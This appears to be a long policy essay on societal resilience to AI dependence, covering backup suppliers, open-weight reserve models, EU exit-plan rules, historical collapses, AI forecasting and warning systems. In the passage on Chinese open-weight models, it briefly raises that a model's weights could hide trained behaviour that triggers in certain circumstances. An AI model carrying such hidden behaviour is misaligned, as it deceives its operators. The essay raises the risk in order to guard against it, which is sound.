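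A safe stop is the best choice where a pause does little harm. A factory can usually stop a robot arm, and a tax office can stop issuing automatic penalties. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a stop that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when hundreds stop at once. Waymo's driverless cars send requests for guidance to a remote specialist when a road is unclear. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped at dark traffic lights, and some blocked junctions. Fleet owners should test what happens when every vehicle sends a request in the same minute.

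Automatic defences also need testing against more than one kind of failure. Spain and Portugal had systems that automatically disconnected customers to save the rest of the grid, and these worked as designed on the day of the blackout. But engineers had built them mainly for a power shortage, which lowers the grid's frequency, and they could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. An owner who replaces people with an automatic fallback has to anticipate the failures, whereas a skilled operator with enough time can sometimes deal with one that nobody anticipated.

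## Choosing what to duplicate, separate or simplify

A fallback costs money even in years when nothing fails, so an owner with ten weak points can rarely afford to protect all of them. There are four main remedies, and each leaves some failures untouched:

| Remedy | Prevents | Doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (spares and duplicates) | Loss of one part, or a surge in demand | A flaw that the duplicate shares | Equipment and staff that are usually idle |
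| Diversity of suppliers | One supplier's fault, bankruptcy or withdrawal | Loss of something all the suppliers need | Testing and maintaining two versions |
| Modularity | A failure spreading to other regions or services | The original failure | A separate reserve for each part |
| Less complexity | Failures of whatever the owner removed | Failures of what remains | A cruder service every day |

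### When a second supplier pays for itself

Suppose a service's AI supplier is down for H hours a year and each of those hours costs c. A second supplier costs F a year. For a share q of the hours when the first supplier is down, the second is no help either, because the two share a part or because the switch fails. The second supplier then saves (1 − q)Hc a year and is worth having if

(1 − q)Hc > F, which is the same as q < 1 − F/(Hc).

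If the first supplier is down for 40 hours a year at €5,000 an hour, outages cost €200,000 a year. A backup at €60,000 a year breaks even when q, the share of those hours when the backup is also down, is 0.7. If the two suppliers fail independently, q is close to zero and the owner gains nearly €140,000 a year. At a q of 0.5 the gain is €40,000, and at 0.8 the owner loses €20,000.

A third supplier is harder to justify. At a q of 0.5, the first two leave 20 hours uncovered, worth €100,000. A third at the same price would have to work in at least 60% of those hours to cover its cost. That is unlikely if failures in a shared data centre or network cause most of them.

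The most uncertain number is usually c. A hospital should include harm to patients in it, which is much harder to value in money than overtime. Averages also hide rare, long losses of service. A 5% chance each year of a 400-hour withdrawal, about as long as the one in June 2026, adds 20 hours, or €100,000, to the average yearly loss. A second American supplier would not reduce that loss if the same export order covered both suppliers.

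### A model on the owner's own machines

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run one of these open-weight models. The developer can't switch off or change a downloaded copy, so it is a good reserve in case an online model is withdrawn. Whoever keeps the copy has to pay for the computers and for people who can run them, and the model is usually less capable than the best ones available online.

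A weaker reserve can be worth more than a stronger one. Suppose a local model costs €90,000 a year and can do 60% of the main model's work, measured by value. If it keeps running through both the ordinary outages and the withdrawal, it saves 60% of €300,000, or €180,000. The net gain is €90,000, compared with €40,000 for the second American supplier in the example at a q of 0.5. These figures are invented, and a real owner would need to check whether the 40% the local model can't do includes anything urgent.

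The best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

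Running a model on a machine with no internet connection stops it from sending data to anyone, but the model could still have hidden behaviour. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to be sure that its developer didn't train it to act differently in certain circumstances. The warning about removal applies mainly to companies that build their everyday products on a Chinese model. A reserve model that handles a small share of the work is easier to replace, though its owner could still lose it overnight if the government banned it.

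A hospital or power company would therefore do better with an American or European open model as its reserve, even a somewhat weaker one, because a reserve only has to deliver the minimum service. A Chinese model is easier to justify for work such as summarising public documents, where a hidden flaw could do little harm.

Offline copies of data and manuals are much cheaper than a second model. A hospital can save each ward's list of patients, medicines and allergies every night on a laptop that stays off the network, where an attacker who wipes the main system can't reach it. The list may be a day old, and somebody has to keep the laptop locked away because it contains private records. The list gives staff the information they need but doesn't do any of the AI's work.

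### Rules that require an exit plan

Most owners can decide for themselves whether to prepare for the loss of a supplier, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union to do so since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, they need a tested plan for leaving the supplier. Most must also test the systems behind those functions at least once a year.

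European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of them mainly develops AI models, although a bank that buys a model through one of those clouds is partly covered.

It is still unclear whether the Act has made any outage shorter, and so far there is more evidence about paperwork. In a 2024 trial run, about 1,000 firms submitted registers, and only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many of the faults may have been minor. But a firm that can't list its suppliers correctly will struggle to find the parts those suppliers share.

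An exit plan doesn't solve the problem of a short outage. Moving a bank's work to another supplier in an orderly way may take months, while the overlapping failures of 3 September 2026 lasted only hours. A supervisor could ask when the bank last moved real work to its alternative supplier and how long that took.

### States that outlived an empire

When the Hittite empire fell shortly after 1200 BCE, its centre in Anatolia collapsed almost completely. Carchemish, in northern Syria, survived under a member of the royal family, and so did several other small states. A likely reason is the empire's loose, almost feudal structure, in which regional rulers shared a culture and political ties with the capital but could govern without it.

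Ugarit is a counter-example because it also had its own king under Hittite overlordship but did not recover for centuries. It depended on sea trade and was begging for grain before it fell, so having a separate government was probably not enough without separate supplies. Carchemish lay inland, out of reach of the raiders' ships, so its political structure may get too much of the credit for its survival. Modularity also saved only some parts of the empire, and the empire itself ended.

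Assyria survived in a harsher way. It kept its king, administration and writing through the first crisis, then weakened for almost two centuries under drought, famine and new enemies. When it recovered in the ninth century BCE, it used conquest to get the supplies it had once obtained by trade. This showed adaptive capacity, but it harmed Assyria's neighbours. A country that rents computing abroad should allow for a much milder version of this, in which countries with data centres serve their own users first during a shortage.

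Egypt broke up among rival pharaohs, but it probably avoided something worse because areas less affected by the drought could make up part of the losses elsewhere. Such help requires links between regions, so separating them completely would prevent it.

The same is true of computing. Suppose each of ten regions normally needs 100 units of capacity, and 150 during a local emergency. Ten separate systems need 1,500 units in total. If the regions can share, and no more than two have an emergency at once, 1,100 units are enough. Separation therefore requires 36% more capacity. A cheaper arrangement is to keep the regions connected but give each one enough equipment to run its essential functions alone, then practise disconnecting it. The regions should also install updates on different days, so that one faulty update can't stop all ten at once.

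### Byzantium's simplification

Duplicates and separate reserves add to what a society must maintain. The best-known example of a state that simplified instead is the Byzantine Empire, which by 642 had lost Egypt and Syria, its richest provinces, to Arab armies. Roman emperors around 300 had responded to a comparable crisis by doubling the army and raising taxes. In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) argues that the Byzantines did the opposite, a strategy he calls "systematic simplification" and considers very rare.

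The Byzantine government halved military pay in 616 and again around 659. By Tainter's account, it could not afford even the remaining quarter of the original pay, so it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. It also merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. Soldiers who had lived on taxes now produced food, and they fought better because they were defending their own farms. The empire recovered, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size.

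Cities in Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. World Archaeology's account of Michael Decker's survey of the period's towns, coins and pottery describes a devastating decline in the seventh century.

Many historians doubt that anyone planned the change as a whole. In *Oikoi stratiōtikoi*, Cosentino finds no single great reform, and he sees clear evidence linking family property to military service only from the eighth century. Even then, soldiers also received pay. In *Constantine VII's Peri ton stratioton*, Górecki (2009) repeats a common observation that no source from the eighth century or earlier suggests that military households had to support a soldier. The first law on soldiers' land dates from about 947–949, nearly three centuries after the supposed grants.

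Few records of any kind survive from the seventh century, so the lack of any mention in them doesn't decide the question. *Тематски војници у византијском друштву*, a Serbian study of the provincial soldiers, argues that a state short of people, money and goods could get most of the troops it needed only by settling them on the land. If so, the emperors may have been improvising.

The state also became simpler in only some respects. Magdalino (2025), reviewing a book by the historian James Howard-Johnston, describes a stripped-down system with little between the imperial court and the village. But the empire was more centralised and militarised than before, and Howard-Johnston thinks peasants probably paid more tax.

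Simplification may not be the main reason the empire survived. In *Coincidence and Complexity*, Haldon (2025) credits a powerful central government, an elite that could not challenge it for long, a shared imperial ideology, good communications and some redundancy among institutions, which cushioned shocks. Mountains and the walls of Constantinople also helped. His earlier book, *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016), adds that provincial elites kept the tax and military systems going because they got something in return.

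Byzantium is therefore good evidence that a state can make its largest expense much cheaper and survive, as long as its centre keeps working, but it gives little reason to think a government can simplify before a crisis forces it to. Tainter himself thinks institutions give up their accustomed way of life only when they can no longer sustain it.

An office can still simplify on a small scale without waiting for a disaster. If it cuts a 40-page application form to four pages, clerks can process it by hand during an outage, and the office may not need a second AI supplier for that service. The shorter form will miss some details, so a few people will receive too much or too little. The office can estimate how many by running last year's applications through the new rules.

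### The case for planned digital reduction

Girard and colleagues would simplify on a far larger scale. They draw on Tainter's idea that a society with mounting problems can collapse, simplify, or use new resources to support more complexity. They think the last option is probably no longer available to digital technology, because humanity has crossed six of the nine planetary boundaries, which are researchers' estimates of safe environmental limits. They also describe a fragile supply chain in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. They conclude that societies should deliberately shrink the digital sector, and that change led by users and local groups is more likely to succeed than orders from above.

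They concede that Tainter studied much smaller and simpler societies, that innovation can delay falling returns, and that the digital sector alone can't show how close a whole society is to collapse. Their environmental argument about crossing the boundaries is a strong reason to reduce pollution but a weaker reason to reduce computing, because farming and burning fuel do much more of the damage. The fragile supply chain is a better argument for using less computing, though larger stocks of chips and a second manufacturer would address it too.

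The main reply is that doing without AI can also lead to deaths and lost income. In the colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by eight percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that does 5,000 examinations a year without AI misses adenomas in about 400 patients that it would have found with AI. If the hospital uses AI that is down 1% of the time, it does about 50 examinations without it and misses adenomas in about four such patients. If its doctors' detection rate without AI has also fallen by six percentage points, the number is about seven. Most adenomas never become cancer, so far fewer patients would die than these numbers suggest, but refusing the AI still does much more harm than its ordinary outages.

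Slack has a similar cost. The €60,000 a hospital spends on a backup supplier could pay for roughly one more nurse, who would help patients every day, while the backup supplier helps them for only 40 hours a year.

These replies are weaker for services where a short failure can kill. If AI saves an ambulance service a few seconds per call but leaves it with nobody who can dispatch by hand, an hour-long outage could outweigh years of small gains. The service could keep people in charge of dispatch and use AI only for advice, though dispatch would then be somewhat slower every day. For colonoscopy, where most patients can wait a week, the hospital can accept much more dependence on AI and spend the money on treatment.

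## Using AI to anticipate shocks and adapt to them

A hospital that depends more on AI is more exposed to AI failures, but it may cope better with a flood or an epidemic if the AI keeps running. Adapting to such a shock takes five steps: detecting the trouble, forecasting its course, deciding what to do, acting, and learning for next time. AI has clearly improved forecasting, but a good forecast helps little if the later steps fail, and the evidence that AI improves the other steps is patchier.

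### Detecting trouble early

On the night of 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system in Boston that scans news reports for signs of disease, sent out an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. It was among the first public alerts about COVID-19. According to the magazine Science, ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts, sent out a more detailed one about half an hour later. HealthMap's lead was too short to make any difference. The system had rated its alert three out of five for seriousness, and its staff took days to realise how much it mattered.

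Hospitals offer better evidence, because they can compare alerts with what happened to each patient. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a prediction tool from Epic, an American hospital software company, that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The figures come from a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, where the tool raised an alert in 18% of about 38,000 hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. (Epic has since changed the tool.)

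A different system did much better at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a doctor or nurse within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. This was not a randomised trial, and staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save. Still, the benefit appeared only where staff responded quickly, so a hospital should measure response times as well as how often the software is right.

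### Storms and floods

The evidence is strongest for hurricanes. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to a storm's actual position than those of the leading European physics-based system, and about as accurate as that system's forecasts for three and a half days ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) puts the gain at an extra day of warning and says that anyone may now download the model.

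These are the company's own figures, but outsiders have found much the same. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports data from a former branch chief of the US National Hurricane Center showing that, up to that point in the 2026 season, the model had predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model and the Center's official forecasts. In early October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. Conventional models had first predicted that it would hit south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model had predicted the Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). One storm is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with two seasons of results. These results can't be assumed to apply to AI models in general, because *New Post-Isaias Analyses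 Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) finds that they differ a good deal in quality.

AI may matter even more for floods, because many rivers in poor countries have no gauges. A Google team (Nearing et al., 2024, in Nature) trained a model on thousands of rivers with gauges and tested it on rivers left out of the training data. Its warnings of extreme floods five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day estimates from the main existing global system.

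It is much harder to say what losses any of this has prevented. A better forecast of a storm's track does not protect a house in the storm's path, and it saves the people inside only if they leave.

### Forecasting contests

Wars, elections and financial crises are harder to forecast than storms, which follow physical laws and leave good records. But AI has also caught up with the best human forecasters on these events, at least on the kinds of questions used in contests. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

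Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026. This is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals each outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a ministry should pick its AI forecasters by their record rather than average as many as it can find.

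The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds that AI likely matches people with exceptional forecasting records on that benchmark. De Neufville had argued that AI could not compete with the best people, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks it is close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

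AI makes forecasting much faster and cheaper. Hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A town that could never have afforded such a team can now ask an AI every morning how likely its river is to flood or its fuel deliveries are to stop.

But contest questions are often about routine events. A typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which can be estimated from many similar quarters. Alexander says it is still unclear how well AI does on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. Emergency planners need answers to these questions most, such as how many people will be cut off if the city closes a bridge tonight. The answers are also hard to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the city had made the other choice.

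### Shocks unlike the past

A model that learns from records may fail when something happens that the records don't contain. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing every Category 3 to 5 hurricane from a weather model's training data and then using it to forecast Category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated them, which is the worst kind of error here because people may be reassured by the forecast. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast strong storms there because it had learned from those in other oceans. So a shock that is new to one region may be manageable if something similar has happened elsewhere, but it is much more dangerous if there is no precedent anywhere.

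Predictions based on people's habits are harder to keep accurate than storm forecasts, because habits change and the physics of storms doesn't. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu cases from what people searched for. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, which came in spring, outside the usual flu season. Later it overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. It was far simpler than today's AI, but a newer system that relies on what people type or buy could fail in the same way.

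Attackers are harder still to anticipate because, unlike hurricanes, they react to predictions. A criminal can buy the same detector as the bank and adjust a scam until it gets through. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), discusses this as the balance between offence and defence. One of its examples is Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds software flaws and reportedly stopped an attack in 2025 before it happened. Attackers can use the same kind of tool, and repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, as the queue of known flaws shows. The report also cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

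Planners can't train a model on a shock that has never happened, but they can still keep some defences that don't depend on a correct forecast, such as spare hospital beds, stored water and people with the authority to improvise.

### What a warning needs

On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for rain in parts of Valencia at about 07:30. The regional government didn't send a phone alert telling people to stay safe until 20:11. By then many had drowned, and more than 220 people died in total. The regional government blamed the river authority for not reporting how fast one ravine was rising, so detection may have been part of the failure. But the alert came more than twelve and a half hours after a correct warning of dangerous rain, and a forecast a day earlier might have lengthened that delay without changing the outcome.

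Earlier warning from AI helps only if an organisation decides quickly enough to act on it. Suppose a hospital on the coast needs 30 hours to move its patients. A reliable forecast 24 hours ahead comes too late. If AI makes the forecast equally reliable 48 hours ahead, the hospital has 18 hours to spare. The move can then succeed if officials take two hours to agree on who gives the order and who pays for the ambulances, but it fails if they take 20, because only 28 hours are left.

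Money and trust affect the decision itself. Let C be what it costs to act, L the harm that acting would avoid if the disaster comes, and p the probability that it comes. Acting is worthwhile when

pL > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

If evacuating a town costs €1 million and would avoid harm valued at €20 million, the mayor should order it at any probability above 5%. But at 5%, 19 out of 20 evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, and after a few false alarms, residents may stay at home. If half of them ignore the order, it avoids only €10 million of harm, and the threshold rises to 10%. The mayor then has to wait for a more certain forecast, which usually comes later, so distrust can cancel out the extra warning time gained from a better model.

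Bangladesh shows how much warnings and preparation can reduce deaths from cyclones. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed fewer than 5,000 in 2007. Between the two storms, the country improved its forecasts, built shelters and embankments, and organised tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings door to door. None of this needed modern AI. The volunteers were neighbours of the people they warned, which probably helped people to believe them.

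### Getting help to people

When COVID-19 stopped much of Togo's economy in 2020, its government wanted to send cash to the poorest people but had no up-to-date register of who they were. Researchers used AI to help identify them (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022). They used satellite images to find the poorest districts and surveyed thousands of people by phone about what they consumed. They then trained a model to link the answers to patterns of phone use, and used it to estimate how much other subscribers consumed. Payments went straight to people's phones.

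The model wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographical methods the government had considered, but 9–35% more than a complete register would have, if Togo had had one. AI was therefore a good substitute only where good administration was missing. The scheme also needed a government willing to pay, donors, and a working phone network. People without phones got nothing, and a long blackout would have stopped payments to everyone else.

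Bengio and colleagues think that AI could speed up work on vaccines and drugs against a new disease. The limit here is that designing them is sometimes already quick. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. For diseases where nobody knows what a vaccine or drug should target, faster design could save years, but the trials would still follow.

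### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have this sort of case in mind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and those who point to clinical trials as if that settled the matter, instead of asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

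They announced these views along with a new research organisation devoted to them, so they have an interest in the gap being real. The funding figures mostly support them. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has made a much larger pledge of $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, but it isn't clear how much of that will go to resilience.

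Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that little is spent on resilience because whoever pays for it bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. It proposes remedies from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including advance commitments, shared protocols and standing bodies where organisations coordinate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that a government can improve resilience without restricting which models companies may release.

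Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering and adapting, and they acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on which measures work against risks from AI. They also warn that repairing one service may not be enough. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Using AI to speed up the airports' own recovery would not have fixed those road and rail delays.

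I think Kapoor and colleagues are right about the benefits of AI but less clearly right about its harms. A health ministry needs approval, a budget and staff before it can use a new tool, while a criminal needs none of these. If institutions slow defence more than attack, the delay that softens AI's effects on employment could also leave a power company several years behind the people trying to break into it. This strengthens the case for resilience but weakens the idea that slow institutions are a source of stability.

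The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 45% of 386 experts surveyed expected people to be only a little resilient, or not at all, once AI plays a much larger part in their lives. Most wanted institutions to act first. These are opinions about the future from people who chose to answer.

### Kemp on democracy

Kemp thinks the main question is who controls the institutions. In an April 2026 talk, reported in Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, he argued that democracy makes societies more durable, that more equal societies are more likely to survive crises, and that AI without stronger checks will probably accelerate problems more than solve them. He suggested that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions about such technologies.

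His dataset can't establish the first claim, because it doesn't record how the states were governed, and very few of them were democracies. Some other evidence supports it. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine (2018) compared 33 ancient societies before and after 22 climate disasters and found that those with broader political participation came through better. The sample is small, and archaeologists have to infer participation from evidence such as building layouts. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Critics have proposed exceptions, but the contrast with the famine of the Great Leap Forward is hard to dismiss.

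Both findings concern how well people fare in a disaster, not how long a society lasts. Modern democracies also tend to be rich, and wealth helps with almost any disaster. Athens, which Kemp praises for filling public offices by lottery, kept its democracy for less than two centuries before Macedon ended it. Participation probably helps a society respond to disasters, but nobody knows whether it helps the society last longer.

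The claim about AI is a forecast and has less evidence behind it. The mechanism is plausible, because a system that helps a government see where people need aid can also help it watch them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A jury is too slow to make decisions during an emergency, but it could decide beforehand at what probability a city should evacuate and who may give the order without asking a minister. Officials could then act within minutes, and residents might trust an order more if people like them had set the rule.

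### One public AI or several

A society learns from a shock when what a few people found out reaches everyone who needs it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a reason to be cautious about using one national AI system to collect and share all such knowledge.

In their model, people start with a piece of private information and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI joins in. In each round its answer is

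ρ × (its last answer) + (1 − ρ) × (a weighted average of what people now believe)

and everyone then gives that answer some weight of their own. A low ρ (rho) means the AI retrains quickly. The trouble is a loop: the AI trains on beliefs that it has already shaped. If it retrains too fast, no range of training weights improves people's knowledge reliably across different communities. The weights matter as well. Where one group is twice the size of the other, an AI that gives the larger group more than 80% of the weight leaves beliefs less accurate than having no AI, and the more the groups keep to themselves, the larger the error.

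The comparison between one system and several is easiest to see in numbers. Take two towns, one twice the size of the other. People in the larger town know the river, and people in the smaller one know the power lines. Everyone is twice as likely to be in touch with someone from their own town as with someone from the other. A score of 1 means that everybody ends up knowing what the specialists knew, and 0 means that the knowledge is lost. With ρ at 0.5, the model gives:

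| Arrangement | River | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| One shared AI | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Two specialised AIs | 0.83 | 0.52 |

(The shared AI trains on each town in proportion to its population, and everyone gives it a weight of 0.2. Each specialised AI trains only on the town that knows its subject, which gives it a weight of 0.3, while the other town gives it 0.1.)

The scores in each of the first two rows always add up to 1. The shared AI uses the same weights for both subjects, so it gives the river town as much influence on power lines, which nobody there knows anything about, as it does on rivers. Specialised systems do better than no AI on both subjects, so their scores add up to more than 1. Replacing them with one shared system must therefore make knowledge of at least one subject worse.

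Much of this comes from the assumptions. People who know nothing start with a belief of zero, and their neighbours average it in as if it were information. Real people often say they don't know. More importantly, a large modern model can learn to give the river authority a lot of weight on rivers and little on electricity, and the proof doesn't cover such a system. Acemoglu and colleagues leave experiments to later work. Their result is best read as a warning about shared systems that can't weight sources by what each one knows about.

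For a public AI, that suggests letting the river authority and the grid operator each maintain their own system, trained on their own measurements. People can still ask a national assistant, as long as it passes their questions to the local systems and identifies which one answered. The owners should keep measurements separate from AI-written text and retrain slowly enough for new observations to come in. Local systems need more staff, which small offices may not have. The systems are also less independent than they look if they all run on one supplier's model.

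### Signs that adaptive capacity is rising

The simplest measure is the time from a warning to the first action that protects someone. In Valencia it was over twelve and a half hours. An agency should record both times for every serious warning and look at the slowest cases as well as the median, because people die in the slow ones. Disasters are rare, so the agency will need drills to get enough cases.

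The second measure is the share of failures whose cause an earlier review had already found. If 12 of 40 failures repeat a known cause in one year and 7 of 40 do two years later, the agency is probably learning. But it may instead have stopped reporting embarrassing failures, so someone outside the agency should check a sample of weeks with few or no reported failures.

Neither measure shows whether the agency itself has become more capable or only its software has. For that, it has to repeat some of the drills without AI. Here are results for an imaginary flood agency:

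| Measure | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from warning to action, with AI | 9 | 4 |
| Hours from warning to action, without AI | 11 | 14 |
| Incidents that repeat a known cause | 12 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

The agency now handles an ordinary flood in less than half the time. In a flood that also cuts off its AI, it would be three hours slower than it was at the start. If its evacuation plan leaves 12 hours for a decision, it can no longer meet that deadline without AI. It should keep the AI but go back to practising without it until the time in the second row is below 12 hours again.
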